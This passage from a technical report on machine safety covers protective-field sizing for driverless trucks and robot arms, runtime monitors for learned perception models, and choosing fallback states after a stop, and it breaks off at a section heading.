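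The truck calculation does not include the distance the person moves. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless trucks, requires personnel detection across the full width of the truck and its load in the direction of travel. The test uses two stationary cylinders. One is 70 mm wide and stands 400 mm tall, about the size of a lower leg, and the other is 200 mm wide and lies on the floor.

On a dry floor, a person who walks straight towards the truck at 1.6 m/s and does not stop will meet it while it is still moving at 1.5 m/s. The field therefore protects an oncoming person only if they notice the truck and stop or step aside. The new ISO 13855 has a calculation for moving machines that includes the person's approach. For this truck, it would add 2.6 m and make the field about 4.7 m long, before any allowance for reach. Few warehouse aisles could accommodate a field that long without constant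 false stops.

#### Fields that change with speed and steering

A truck with a fixed field of 2.13 m could not drive up to a rack or a loading station, because the field would reach the obstacle and stop the truck. The controller therefore switches between stored fields. The example truck needs a field of 0.83 m at 1.0 m/s and 0.43 m at 0.5 m/s.

The switch has to follow the truck's measured speed, not the speed its program requested. If the controller selects the 0.83 m field while the truck is still moving at 2 m/s, the truck will be moving at 1.8 m/s when it hits a person at the edge of that field.

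A truck needs additional fields for turning. In a left turn, a straight field extends into the racks on the right and causes false stops, and it may miss a person on the left, where the truck is about to go. The controller therefore uses the steering angle to select a field that bends with the path. The rear of a long truck can also swing outwards as it turns, and the front field does not cover that movement.

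#### People the scanner cannot detect in time

A longer field does not help when a rack hides the person. Suppose someone steps out from behind a rack 1 m in front of the example truck. The truck covers 0.6 m before it starts to brake and hits the person at about 1.7 m/s, even though every part of the monitor works as designed. To stop within 1 m and keep its margin, the truck would have to pass the end of the rack at no more than about 1.15 m/s. Or the site can put up a barrier that makes people step out further from the truck, where the scanner can detect them sooner.

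Most truck scanners monitor a flat plane near the floor. They can detect ankles but miss an upper body leaning into the truck's path or a load that sticks out above the plane. A pallet that overhangs the truck by 10 cm on each side needs a field at least 20 cm wider, and the controller needs a reliable signal that such a pallet is on board. In the 2019 accident described above, the worker was between two pallets when the vehicle pinned her, so a field drawn only around the vehicle's body might not have been enough.

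Blind spots also arise at the corners of the truck, behind raised forks and beside the load when the truck reverses. A DGUV study of laser scanners found that detection zones in practice sometimes have the wrong dimensions, and that a scanner's measurements are very imprecise at the fringes. Walking around the truck with a test piece is therefore a much better check than looking at a drawing of the field on a screen.

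#### Muting

Muting is the automatic, temporary suspension of a safeguard. A light curtain at the entrance to a cell has to let pallets through without stopping the robot, so additional sensors recognise a pallet on the conveyor and mute the curtain while the pallet passes. A similar problem occurs when a truck picks up a pallet, because the pallet enters the truck's protective field.

While the safeguard is muted, a person can get in unnoticed or be standing between the truck and the loading station. Muting therefore has to be difficult to trigger by accident and has to end as soon as the pallet has passed. Until then, people need some other protection, such as a very low speed. At 0.3 m/s, the example truck stops within 12 cm, but a bumper or another sensor has to trigger the stop. ISO 10218-2 has a separate clause on muting for robot cells.

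### When contact is acceptable

A worker who hands parts to the robot cannot stay 1.86 m away from it. Power and force limiting instead allows the robot to touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below set limits. Hartmann and colleagues describe two kinds of contact that the designer has to assess under ISO 10218-2.

- In transient contact, the robot strikes a part of the body that can move away.
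- In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a part of the body, such as a hand against a table, so that it cannot move away.

Annex M of the standard lists limits for 29 body regions, based on pain thresholds in ISO/TS 15066. The annex is informative, but the standard's main text refers to it and requires the integrator to measure forces and pressures. A speed limit alone therefore does not prove that contact will be harmless.

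For transient contact, the designer can estimate a safe speed by treating the body as a spring. The energy of the impact must not compress the spring so far that the force exceeds the limit F_max. Tonola and colleagues write the resulting speed limit as:

v_max = (F_max / √k) × √(1/m_r + 1/m_h)

Here k is the stiffness of the body region, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body region. For example, if the chest has a force limit of 280 N, a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective mass of 40 kg, a robot with an effective mass of 5 kg could move at up to 0.84 m/s, and one of 20 kg at up to about 0.5 m/s. The same calculation gives 0.28 m/s for a loaded 1,950 kg truck. ISO 10218-2 does not cover such trucks, but the comparison gives an idea of how severe the wet-floor collision at 1 m/s would be.

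Power and force limiting can replace separation where the robot is light, moves slowly and has a blunt tool. Designers can lower the contact pressure further with rounded edges and soft surfaces. A robot holding a knife or a sharp sheet of metal remains dangerous at speeds that would be harmless for a padded gripper, and contact with the head or face needs its own risk assessment. For faster work, Hartmann and colleagues expect separation monitoring or a fence to remain the better choice in many cases. A cell can also combine the methods by letting the robot move fast while everyone is far away and, when someone approaches, slowing it to a speed at which contact is acceptable.

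### Attempts to reduce needless stops

A person who works beside the robot all day may be inside the protective separation distance most of the time, even when standing still or turning away. If the system assumes that this person could walk towards the arm at 1.6 m/s at any moment, the arm will hardly move. One remedy is to recalculate the arm's path during movement to avoid places where the person's presence would slow it down. Tonola and colleagues report efficiency gains of up to 60% with this method.

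#### Predicting the person's movement

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) use the person's measured acceleration as well as their speed. If a worker slows down while approaching a table, the system can predict that they will stop there, so the arm can keep moving.

The prediction feeds a control barrier function, which stays at or above zero as long as the system is safe. Here the function is the smallest distance predicted during a worst-case stop, minus the minimum distance C. The controller may choose only accelerations that keep the function from falling too quickly as it approaches zero. If it cannot find one, it brakes as hard as the motors allow.

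Parma and colleagues tested two controllers built on this function. The free-path controller may move the arm well away from its planned path to avoid a person. The path-keeping controller can slow the arm and limits how far it may deviate from the path. They compared both with a standard controller that applies the usual speed limit and never leaves the path. All three ran the same pick-and-place task in simulation for 15,000 seconds, with the same recording of human movement.

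| Controller | Laps completed | Planned points reached |
|---|---|---|
| Standard separation monitoring | 41 | 100% |
| Path-keeping | 789 | 92.91% |
| Free-path | 994 | 62.91% |

The study's headline figure, a 63% reduction in error, compares the two new controllers with each other. In simulation, the arm deviated from its path by an average of 0.0143 m with the path-keeping controller and 0.0384 m with the free-path controller. In tests on a real UR10e arm, the reduction was about 51%. Neither percentage measures a gain in safety or productivity over standard separation monitoring. The productivity comparison with standard monitoring is 789 laps against 41, though the path-keeping controller missed about 7% of the points it was supposed to reach.

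In the real tests, the predicted distance was also sometimes below the minimum while the arm was still moving towards the person. This happened when the person's motion changed faster than the arm could reverse. Parma and colleagues call this a potentially hazardous state and suggest increasing C to remedy it. They set C at 0.25 m in their tests, compared with 0.85 m in the example cell, and a larger value would mean fewer extra laps. These results are evidence against their conclusion that the method mathematically guarantees safety, because the guarantee depends on the person's acceleration staying roughly constant while the arm brakes.

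The software that calculates the arm's movement also failed to finish in time in 0.0004% of control cycles, and the arm repeated its previous command. At 500 cycles a second, that would be about 58 failures in an eight-hour shift. A single failure lasts 2 milliseconds and hardly matters, but several in a row could matter if a person approached suddenly.

Lap counts and average errors come mostly from ordinary movements. A worker who trips towards the arm once a year would barely change them, and a recording made on ordinary days may include nothing similar. Testing the prediction where it is weakest would require many deliberate lunges, stumbles and sudden reversals, preferably with a dummy.

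#### Fitting the field to where people work

In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) reported a method that leaves the robot's controller unchanged. They installed a camera in two working factory cells and recorded where people went over several shifts. Software distinguished people working at the cell from people passing by.

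A large protective field allows the robot to move fast, but passers-by often walk into it and stop the robot. With a small field there are fewer stops, but the robot has to run more slowly or brake harder. For each possible field, the method calculates the permitted speed v from the separation formula and replays the recorded movements to count the stops. It then chooses the field with the lowest cost:

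cost = c_s × (rate of stops) + c_p × (1 − v / v_nom)

The robot's nominal speed is v_nom. The weights c_s and c_p are the working time lost by stopping and by running slowly, respectively. In the cell described in detail, the safety distance fell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. Bajrami and colleagues treat the figures as indicative because they come from only two sites.

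The camera is not connected to the safety functions. A safety engineer reviews the proposed field and has to validate it like any other, and the existing laser scanner still stops the robot. If the camera data are wrong about where people walk, the field may be less productive, but the stopping distance must still satisfy the formula for a person walking at 1.6 m/s. A visitor who comes once a year therefore has the same protection as a daily worker, as long as the visitor does not run.

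The recordings could not justify lowering the walking speed or the reach in the formula, even if they showed only slow, careful workers. Suppose a camera observes ten shifts in which nobody runs into the field. If runs occur at a constant average rate, this result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of about 0.3 per shift, or one run every three or four shifts.

Bajrami and colleagues could not find test customers beyond the two companies. Firms worried about data protection and were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its acceptance test, because any change requires a new risk assessment. The method may therefore be most useful while a cell is being planned, though at that stage there are no recordings of people working in it.

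## Detecting bad conditions, failing sensors and unfamiliar inputs

The stopping distances in the previous section hold only for a truck whose scanner works, whose tyres grip and whose position estimate is correct. Any of these can fail while the aisle is empty. Dust settles on the scanner, low sun shines into a camera, oil leaks onto the floor, or someone moves a stack of pallets that the truck was using as a landmark. Nobody is in danger until someone steps into the aisle, but the truck may then stop too late or not at all.

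*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a proposal for grading how far robots deserve trust, recommends that designers give each monitored condition a signal, a limit, a response, a deadline for that response, and someone who confirms or resolves the event. Deadlines vary widely. An alarm about a dirty scanner is useful until the next person appears, while an alarm about a skidding wheel is useful for only a few tenths of a second.

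### Scanners that check themselves

A safety laser scanner sends infrared pulses out through a window and times their echoes. If dirt on the window absorbs the pulses, a person in the protective field may return no echo, which looks the same as an empty aisle. The scanner in SICK's *Operating Instructions outdoorScan3* (2019) therefore continuously measures the contamination on its window and, if it becomes severe, switches off its safety outputs, which stops the machine. To protect against tampering, it also switches them off if it detects no object within range for a long time. This causes false stops in a large empty yard, so SICK lets customers disable the check if they regularly look for objects within 50 mm of the window.

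A misaligned scanner still returns clean echoes, but from the wrong place. On a fixed machine, the installer can store the outline of a wall or door frame, and the scanner stops the machine when the measured outline no longer matches. SICK's *Operating instructions microScan3 Safety laser scanner* (2016) rates this check at performance level d, the same as the protective field. A moving truck has no fixed outline to compare against, so its owner has to check the alignment with a test piece.

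These self-checks cause many false stops. Fog, insects, condensation, nearby welding cables or another scanner's beam can stop the machine with nobody in the field. Outdoors, SICK expects 99% availability with a 4 m field, as long as rain stays within 10 mm an hour and visibility is at least 50 m. If availability means the share of working time, the other 1% is about five minutes in an eight-hour shift. Vision Systems Design's *Safety laser scanner from SICK designed for outdoor applications* gives a sunlight limit of 40,000 lux, which direct summer sun can exceed. Indoors, safety hardware that works well on a dry factory floor often fails in a refrigerated plant, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *The Rise of Human-Robot Interaction*.

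An engineer can reduce false stops by setting the scanner to respond only after several scans in a row detect an object, which filters out raindrops and insects. SICK recommends at least four scans outdoors, up from a default of two. If one scan takes 40 ms, the extra two add 80 ms to the response time, and a truck moving at 2 m/s travels 16 cm in 80 ms. The protective field then has to be 16 cm longer, and a longer field detects more rain.

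Shortening the field also helps, but the truck then has to slow down. SICK recommends a field of at most 2 m in fog with visibility below 50 m. With a 2 m field, the example truck from the previous section could travel at up to 1.9 m/s on dry ground and 1.6 m/s on wet ground. SICK now advertises a function that adjusts a vehicle's speed to the weather.

### Dust in the air and dirt on the lens

Many robots also carry a lidar without a safety rating, which they use for navigation and recognition. *AVD* (2026) describes tests of one on a remotely driven wheelchair whose automatic stop relies mainly on lidar. Over 2,025 scans, the lidar kept on average 95.9% of its clear-air returns in water mist and 92.6% in dust, but only 76.6% with a thin film over its aperture. The targets were about 1 m away or closer, and the test counted echoes from the area ahead without checking that they came from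 the target, so these figures are not detection rates.

An average also does not show where echoes are missing. A lidar that loses every fourth echo evenly across its view still receives plenty from a person's leg, but one that loses a quarter of its view as a single block cannot detect anyone there. A health monitor should therefore count echoes separately in each direction.

Dust can also produce too many echoes. *Autoware in Construction* (2026), which adapts open-source driving software to building sites, describes how a dense cloud close to the lidar can return the strongest echo and hide what is behind it. Echoes from dust are usually weak, so a filter removes weak points that are not part of the ground. But *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a catalogue of camera, lidar and radar faults, lists dark or absorptive materials among those that reflect too little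 laser energy. A filter strict enough to remove the dust could also remove a worker in dark overalls, so an engineer should test it with dark clothing before trusting its output.

A lidar can fail by sending poor data or by sending nothing new. *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) uses two parallel checks to detect both failures. A learned model reconstructs the lidar's normal behaviour, and a lasting rise in its reconstruction error indicates that the data have degraded. A simple timer measures the age of the latest reading. If either check fails, the robot switches from lidar to radar to track its position. In dense smoke, the learned check triggered the switch on one route, and the timer triggered it in a round tunnel where the lidar readings had gone stale. The learned check alone might have missed the stale readings.

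### Lost positions and slippery floors

In one of Negri's scenarios for the Amazon robot, somebody moves a stack of pallets and the robot's position error grows beyond 0.2 m, but nothing triggers it to find its position again. In another, the robot's motion sensor drifts by 0.8 degrees per second. If nothing corrected this drift, a robot driving at 2 m/s would be 0.2 m off its line in less than four seconds. The robot's own estimate would look steady throughout, so the error can be detected only by comparing that estimate with a second source, such as scanner readings matched to the map.

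The same kind of comparison detects a slipping wheel when the wheel-speed sensor reads zero but the scanner readings show the racks still moving past. By then the robot is already sliding. Nolte and colleagues mention a proposal for automated vehicles to perform occasional manoeuvres that test what they can still do. A warehouse robot could brake hard in an empty aisle once an hour and compare its stopping distance with the expected one. This would detect worn brakes or tyres, but not an oil spill two aisles away.

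### Three kinds of monitor for a learned model

A learned model that detects people can fail on a camera image even when the sensor is healthy and the light is good. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor for such models.

- A conditions monitor checks whether the machine is within its stated operating envelope. It applies rules to sensor values, such as "between 1,000 and 10,000 lux". Engineers can verify each rule, but the rules usually need sensors other than the camera.
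- An input monitor checks whether an image resembles the training data. Dario and colleagues compute four properties of every training image: brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. They fit a statistical distribution to each property and cut off the most extreme values, for example 1%. If a new image is outside any of the four ranges, the monitor rejects it before the model processes it.
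- A model monitor looks for signs that the model itself is failing. Dario and colleagues use box abstraction. They record the values in the model's last layer for every correct detection in training and sort them into groups. The smallest and largest values in each group form the sides of a box. If a new detection produces values outside every box, the monitor rejects it.

Monitoring can be divided into operational design domain, out-of-distribution and out-of-model-scope monitoring. A model monitor can use box abstraction, measure the model's confidence, or check whether objects vanish and reappear between successive frames.

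*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the differences with software that recognises European traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the software's operating envelope. A rare European sign is inside the envelope, but the training images may include too few examples of it. The model may also fail to learn another sign because of how its developers configured the training.

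The yellow vests in Negri's scenario, like the rare sign, are unfamiliar content. The light, the temperature and the robot's position are within limits. A vest several metres away covers few pixels, so it hardly changes the brightness and saturation of the whole image, and the four-property monitor would probably accept the image. Dario and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar content is harder to detect than a change in an image's appearance and requires more complex methods.

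### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues tested one monitor of each kind on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The conditions monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside a cone of permitted positions and tilt angles. It did not check the weather or the light, because the dataset did not record them.

Only 7,868 of the dataset's 12,212 synthetic training images, about 64%, lay inside the stated envelope. Dario and colleagues discarded the rest before training a small, fast detector, which they tested on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of these by a strict criterion, which required the predicted and true rectangles to share at least 70% of their combined area.

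Three measures describe each monitor, all as shares of the whole test set. The safety gain is the share of images that the detector got wrong and the monitor rejected. The residual hazard is the share that the detector got wrong and the monitor accepted. The availability cost is the share that the detector got right but the monitor rejected. For comparison, the last column, calculated from these measures, shows the safety gain of a monitor that rejected the same number of images at random.

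| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Safety gain of random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 4.1% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 3.9% |
| Model | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Conditions and input | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 7.0% |
| Conditions and model | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 5.6% |
| Input and model | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 5.5% |
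| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 8.2% |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the detector's errors. They rejected about 41% of the images, and the detector had been right on three quarters of those. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical systems.

They also conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. The random column weakens this conclusion, since random rejections would add up in much the same way. On these ordinary images, the conditions and input monitors did little better than chance, while the model monitor caught almost twice as many errors as chance would. When added to the other two, the input monitor caught errors on another 2.3% of the images but also rejected another 10.8% on which the detector was right.

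#### Corrupted images

In a second test, Dario and colleagues applied five kinds of corruption to the same images, each at three levels of severity. They left the aircraft's position data unchanged, so the conditions monitor could not detect the corruption and was not part of the test. The table gives the results at medium severity, again as shares of all images.

| Corruption | Detector wrong | Input monitor: safety gain | Input monitor: availability cost | Model monitor: safety gain |
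|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 45.1% | 44.6% | 53.7% | 12.8% |
| Defocus blur | 42.1% | 42.1% | 57.9% | 9.4% |
| Fog | 26.1% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 5.7% |
| Frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 60.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 3.7% |

The input monitor caught every error under defocus blur and noise because it rejected every image. That may be acceptable for a broken camera, but the monitor rejected almost every image even under the mildest noise, when the detector was still right on 68% of the images.

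By contrast, frosted blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the input monitor still rejected only about 19% of the images, the same share as without corruption. The monitor missed about 85% of the errors. This may be the most important row for a warehouse, because a camera in a cold store can frost over.

#### From a runway to a warehouse aisle

A warehouse designer can reuse the three kinds of monitor, the order in which they run, and the measures. The conditions and input monitors can run before the model, and the model monitor has to run after it. The percentages do not apply to a warehouse, because they depend on synthetic aerial images, one small detector and a strict measure of error.

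Every test image also contained exactly one runway, so a missing detection was always an error. In an aisle, an image without a person is normal, so a missing detection may be correct. The box monitor examines only the model's detections, so it cannot catch the model's most dangerous error, which is missing a person entirely. A second sensor that detects an obstacle where the camera model finds nothing would be a better check.

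Dario and colleagues also assumed that the aircraft's position was correct. A warehouse robot with a wrong position estimate could pass every check on where it may drive and still be somewhere it is not allowed.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose an input monitor checks four properties, and each check wrongly flags 1% of normal frames. If the flags never coincide, the monitor flags 4% of normal frames. With a camera that takes 10 frames a second, that means 24 false alarms a minute. The alarms would come every 2.5 seconds on average, so a robot that stopped for each one would hardly move.

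The usual remedy is to act only after several flags in a row. Requiring five flags adds about half a second at 10 frames a second, during which a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 1 m. It should also make false stops rare. If false flags were independent, the chance of five in a row would be 0.04⁵, or about one in ten million, which gives one false stop per robot in roughly 35 eight-hour shifts. A zone with 40 robots would still have about one a shift.

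False flags are rarely independent, though. The robot takes 1.5 seconds to cross a 3 m patch of sunlight, so the patch can trigger 15 flags in a row on every pass. Waiting for five flags filters out brief flickers but does not prevent this kind of false stop. The site could shade the window, or the developers could add images of sunlit floors to the training data.

The rule also delays the response to real exits by more than half a second if the monitor misses some bad frames. A monitor that has an independent 80% chance of flagging each bad frame needs 10 frames on average to produce five flags in a row. That takes one second, during which the robot covers about 2 m. Requiring three flags in any five frames would cut the delay to about 0.4 seconds, but with the 4% false-flag rate it would cause about 100 false stops a shift.

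A milder response makes false alarms less disruptive. Negri would apply the slowdown to 0.5 m/s within two seconds, described in the warehouse envelope above, to any unfamiliar input, drift or degraded sensor, and keep the emergency stop for more serious risks. Slowing evenly from 2.0 m/s in that time takes 2.5 m, so this response suits only conditions that develop before a person is close.

#### Changes too slow for a single frame

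A monitor that checks one frame at a time can miss slow drift. Hodge and colleagues contrast a sudden lighting failure in a warehouse with the growth of plants around a farm robot, and call for monitoring over several time spans. One method they describe is the control chart, long used in manufacturing to distinguish a process's normal variation from a lasting change.

In Negri's lighting scenario, recognition accuracy falls by 6.5 percentage points in three months, or about 0.07 points a day. Negri would require an investigation within 24 hours once a safety indicator has worsened by more than 5%. At a constant rate of decline, accuracy would take about ten weeks to reach that threshold. The site would also need a way to measure accuracy during operation, but a robot has no record of the people it failed to recognise. Staff could label a sample of images each week, or the robot could compare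 its camera detections with those of its laser scanner.

A sensor's own signal may give an earlier warning. In another scenario, the lidar's signal-to-noise ratio falls from 35 to 18 dB, a fiftyfold drop in signal power relative to the noise, while recognition gradually gets worse. The 30 dB limit from the warehouse envelope above would trigger an alarm after the first 5 dB of that 17 dB fall.

### Linking uncertainty to causes

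The monitors above treat every departure from normal alike, though fog is more dangerous when a robot is near people than when it is in a locked aisle. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) try to weigh conditions by the harm they can lead to. Their example is a self-parking car that has to detect pedestrians.

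1. Engineers start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and list the events that lead to it.
2. They arrange these events in a fault tree, which shows whether an event needs all of its causes or just one of them.
3. They attach measurable conditions to the events, such as light in lux, visibility in fog, rainfall, a wet surface and the car's speed.
4. They convert the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a probability that depends on its causes. Experts supply the first probabilities, and simulations can refine them.
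5. While the car is driving, the network takes in the current conditions and calculates how much confidence the object detector deserves.

For example, suppose fog makes the detector miss a pedestrian 10% of the time, and poor light does so 5% of the time. If either cause is enough and the two are independent, the probability of a miss is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%. If a pedestrian is present 20% of the time, the probability that one is present and missed is 2.9%. In an area closed to pedestrians, that probability would be close to zero, and the car could keep driving in the same fog. The independence assumption is doubtful, because fog and darkness affect the same camera and may be much worse together.

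The network also includes the detector's uncertainty. To estimate it, the software runs the detector several times on the same image, switching off randomly chosen parts of the detector each time, and measures how much the answers differ. A large spread suggests that the detector has little basis for its answer.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated the method in a driving simulator, where a script changed the weather and the network updated its confidence. They report no missed exits or false stops, so the demonstration does not show whether low confidence comes before errors.

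They also derived envelope limits automatically from simulation records, and some of the rules make little sense. In one set of conditions, a car at 50 km/h is outside the envelope, but a car at 60 km/h is inside it if rainfall is at most 1.84 cm an hour. In heavier rain, the car at 60 km/h is inside the envelope only if visibility is below about 2.6 km. The rules probably reflect which combinations occurred in the simulations. An engineer reading them would notice the problem, but a monitor that loaded them automatically would enforce them.

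### Should a learned component carry a safety function?

In EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, Michael Bearman argues that AI may steer a warehouse robot but must not decide whether it stops before reaching a worker. SupplyChainBrain identifies Bearman as a Vecna Robotics executive. Bearman wants warehouses to keep the separate, verifiable stop used in traditional machinery safety, mainly because nobody can fully predict how a learned model will behave in unusual situations.

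A safety-rated laser scanner meets performance level d, which corresponds to less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Negri's target for the Amazon robot's perception is to detect at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 test scenarios, which would allow it to miss hazards in up to 1,000 scenarios.

The two figures measure different things, however. A performance level does not account for what a working scanner cannot detect. According to SICK, the microScan3 does not detect transparent objects, so it can miss a pane of glass every time even when it is working correctly. It also cannot measure the grip of the floor or recognise what the robot is carrying.

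Bearman's example illustrates this limit. In 2018, a robot at a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site, and 24 went to hospital. EHS Today uses the case to argue for assessing each site's risks, including potholes and uneven floors, before installing robots. That assessment can remove some hazards in advance, but it cannot detect a leak that starts during operation.

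Negri draws the opposite lesson from such cases. Classical safety standards assume that designers can specify a machine's behaviour completely, list its faults and validate it once. Most of the scenarios Negri selected involve wrong assumptions in the software rather than broken hardware. The existing robot's local safety logic checks only the distance to nearby objects and has two states, normal operation and emergency stop. Negri proposes adding a supervisor above the navigation software. It would detect unfamiliar inputs, drift, delays and degraded sensors, predict short-term risk, and choose a graduated response.

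Negri's slides list all eight safety requirements as satisfied by this design, but that is a judgement about the architecture. In March 2026, simulation was still under way, and Amazon had not yet scheduled the first trial, which was to run 10 robots for 30 days.

Several of Negri's scenarios also support Bearman. A laser scanner detects a leg whether or not the person wears a yellow vest, and it supplies its own light, so a change of lamps does not affect it. These scenarios are dangerous mainly if the robot relies on learned recognition to stop for people. The case for a learned monitor is much stronger for exits that the scanner cannot detect, such as a glass door, a load that has shifted above the scan plane, or a spill in the camera's view.

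Both sides could accept a robot in which the rated scanner can always stop the motors and the learned monitor can only slow the robot down or stop it earlier. The monitor must not be able to shorten a protective field, mute a scanner or restart the robot. If the monitor then misses an exit from the operating envelope, the robot is still as safe as it was without the monitor, and a false alarm delays work.

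This arrangement no longer works once a site uses the monitor to justify a higher speed. If the site raises the limit from 1.26 to 2.0 m/s because a camera now detects spills, the camera has become a safety function, even if the site doesn't label it as one. People can be injured if the camera fails to detect that the vehicle has left its operating envelope, so it needs the same kind of evidence as the brakes.

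Nolte and colleagues make a similar division for road vehicles, based on how much time each task allows. Adapting the route to weakened sensors can take seconds, but critical errors need a much faster response, which may require a separate fallback layer. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that monitors can also fail, through stale data, wrong thresholds or more alerts than anyone can handle. Protection on the robot therefore has to keep working when a central monitoring service fails.

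## Choosing the state to fall back to

Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. A robot arm moving empty over a table can brake when a monitor detects that it has left its operating envelope. But if the arm is holding a 10 kg casting above someone's hands, cutting its power could drop the casting. Gill-Lakhowal wants engineers to approve exit states in advance. A plant's existing state models, such as PackML for packaging machines, may already define some of these states, but someone has to check which actions the models cover.

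### Four questions

An engineer can answer four questions for each phase of a task, such as approaching, gripping, carrying or releasing, and store a fallback for that phase. The machine then doesn't have to compute a fallback when the monitor triggers.

1. Can the machine hold still without power? A truck on a level floor can. So can an arm with spring-applied brakes on its joints, as long as the brakes can carry the arm and its load. A robot that balances on two legs cannot.
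2. Is it holding a load, or pressing on a person? A vacuum gripper may need power to keep hold of a part. A person whom the arm is pressing against a table needs the force to end, and brakes alone do not end it. The robot's own readings may leave the question open. A closed gripper, for example, does not confirm a secure grasp, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, note.
3. Does its position block an exit? This could be a fire door, an aisle, or the gate through which a person inside the cell would leave.
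4. Does anything depend on it continuing? A second arm may be carrying the other end of the same panel, or a furnace may be overheating the part that the robot was about to take out.

The table matches the answers to five fallbacks.

| Fallback | When it suits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing | The machine can still detect people and stop for them, but conditions are getting worse | A heavy machine can injure someone even at low speed |
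| Holding under power (category 2) | The load or the machine's balance depends on the motors | The power or the controller fails during the hold |
| Retreating | The machine is pressing on someone or blocking an exit, and the way back is clear | It backs into somebody else |
| Controlled stop, then power removal (category 1) | The machine and its load stay put without power, and the controller still works | The controller fails while the machine is braking |
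| Immediate power removal (category 0) | Nobody can trust the controller or the motors any more | The arm sags, leaves its path or drops its load |

The answers can conflict. If the controller of an arm with a vacuum gripper fails, the power should go off because the motors may move unpredictably, but it should also stay on because the part would otherwise fall. None of the five fallbacks resolves this conflict, but a gripper that holds the part by spring force does, because it keeps its grip without power. Finding such a conflict before ordering the gripper is much cheaper than finding it afterward.

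### What can go wrong with each fallback

Slowing from 2.0 to 0.5 m/s removes about 94% of a truck's kinetic energy, but 0.5 m/s is still faster than the 0.28 m/s calculated above for a blow to the chest from a loaded 1,950 kg truck. Slowing is therefore a reasonable response to a dirty camera while the laser scanner can still stop the truck, but a poor one to a failed scanner, because the truck would be unable to detect anyone.

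#### Sagging arms and dropped loads

Brakes take time to engage. If the motor on a vertical axis loses power 0.1 s before the brake grips, and the axis falls freely meanwhile, it drops about 5 cm. Friction in the gears usually reduces this, but a hand under the tool may have less than 5 cm of clearance. In a controlled stop, the motor carries the weight until the brake has engaged, so the arm hardly drops, though a worn brake may let it creep down afterwards. The site can test for this at the start of a shift by driving the motor against the closed brake and measuring whether the joint turns.

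Holding the arm under power prevents it from sagging only while the power and the controller keep working. If the arm drifts during the hold, the standstill monitor normally cuts the power, and the arm may then sag. An arm that relies on this fallback therefore still needs good brakes.

Grippers differ in what they do when power is lost. An electromagnet releases the part immediately. A vacuum gripper with a check valve holds the part until too much air leaks in, so someone has to lower or support it before then. A part that comes loose from an arm moving at 1 m/s, 1.5 m above the floor, lands about half a metre further on, which may be outside the area the engineer considered dangerous. A spring-closed gripper keeps holding the part, but it can also keep a finger trapped. Where people reach into the gripper, its force must be low enough for them to pull free, or they need a release within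 reach.

#### A person trapped by a robot that has stopped correctly

Brakes hold an arm wherever it stops. If a person is caught between the arm and a fixture, the arm keeps pressing on them even when every safety function has worked as designed. A stopped truck can also keep a person trapped. In the 2019 pallet accident, a working emergency stop would have ended the push, but someone would still have had to move the vehicle to free the worker.

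An arm with power can back off a few centimetres along the path it has just travelled, which was clear a moment earlier. It has to move slowly while measuring the contact force. If the force rises, the arm is moving the wrong way and has to stop again.

Once the power is off, people have to free the trapped person by hand, usually by releasing a brake and pushing the arm away. Releasing the brake on a joint that carries the arm's weight can let the arm fall onto the person, so someone has to support the arm first. The trapped worker may be unable to reach the release, and colleagues who have never used it will lose time finding it.

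#### A truck in front of a fire door

Microsoft's rule against robots stopping in front of emergency exits means that a truck needs a map of places where it must not stop. If it has to stop while it is in one of these places, its options depend on the reason for the stop.

- If the battery is low or a camera is dirty, the truck can first drive clear at low speed. A truck 1.5 m long that has to clear a 1.2 m doorway at 0.3 m/s needs nine seconds.
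- If a person is in the protective field, the truck has to stop at once, even in front of the door, and clear the doorway when the person has left.
- If the scanner has failed, the truck cannot detect people and must not move by itself. Somebody has to come and move it.

The last case needs planning because spring-applied brakes lock when the power is off. To move a loaded truck away from the door, someone has to release its brakes manually and perhaps tow it. If the only person trained to do this works the day shift, the door may stay blocked all night.

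### Holding still or backing away

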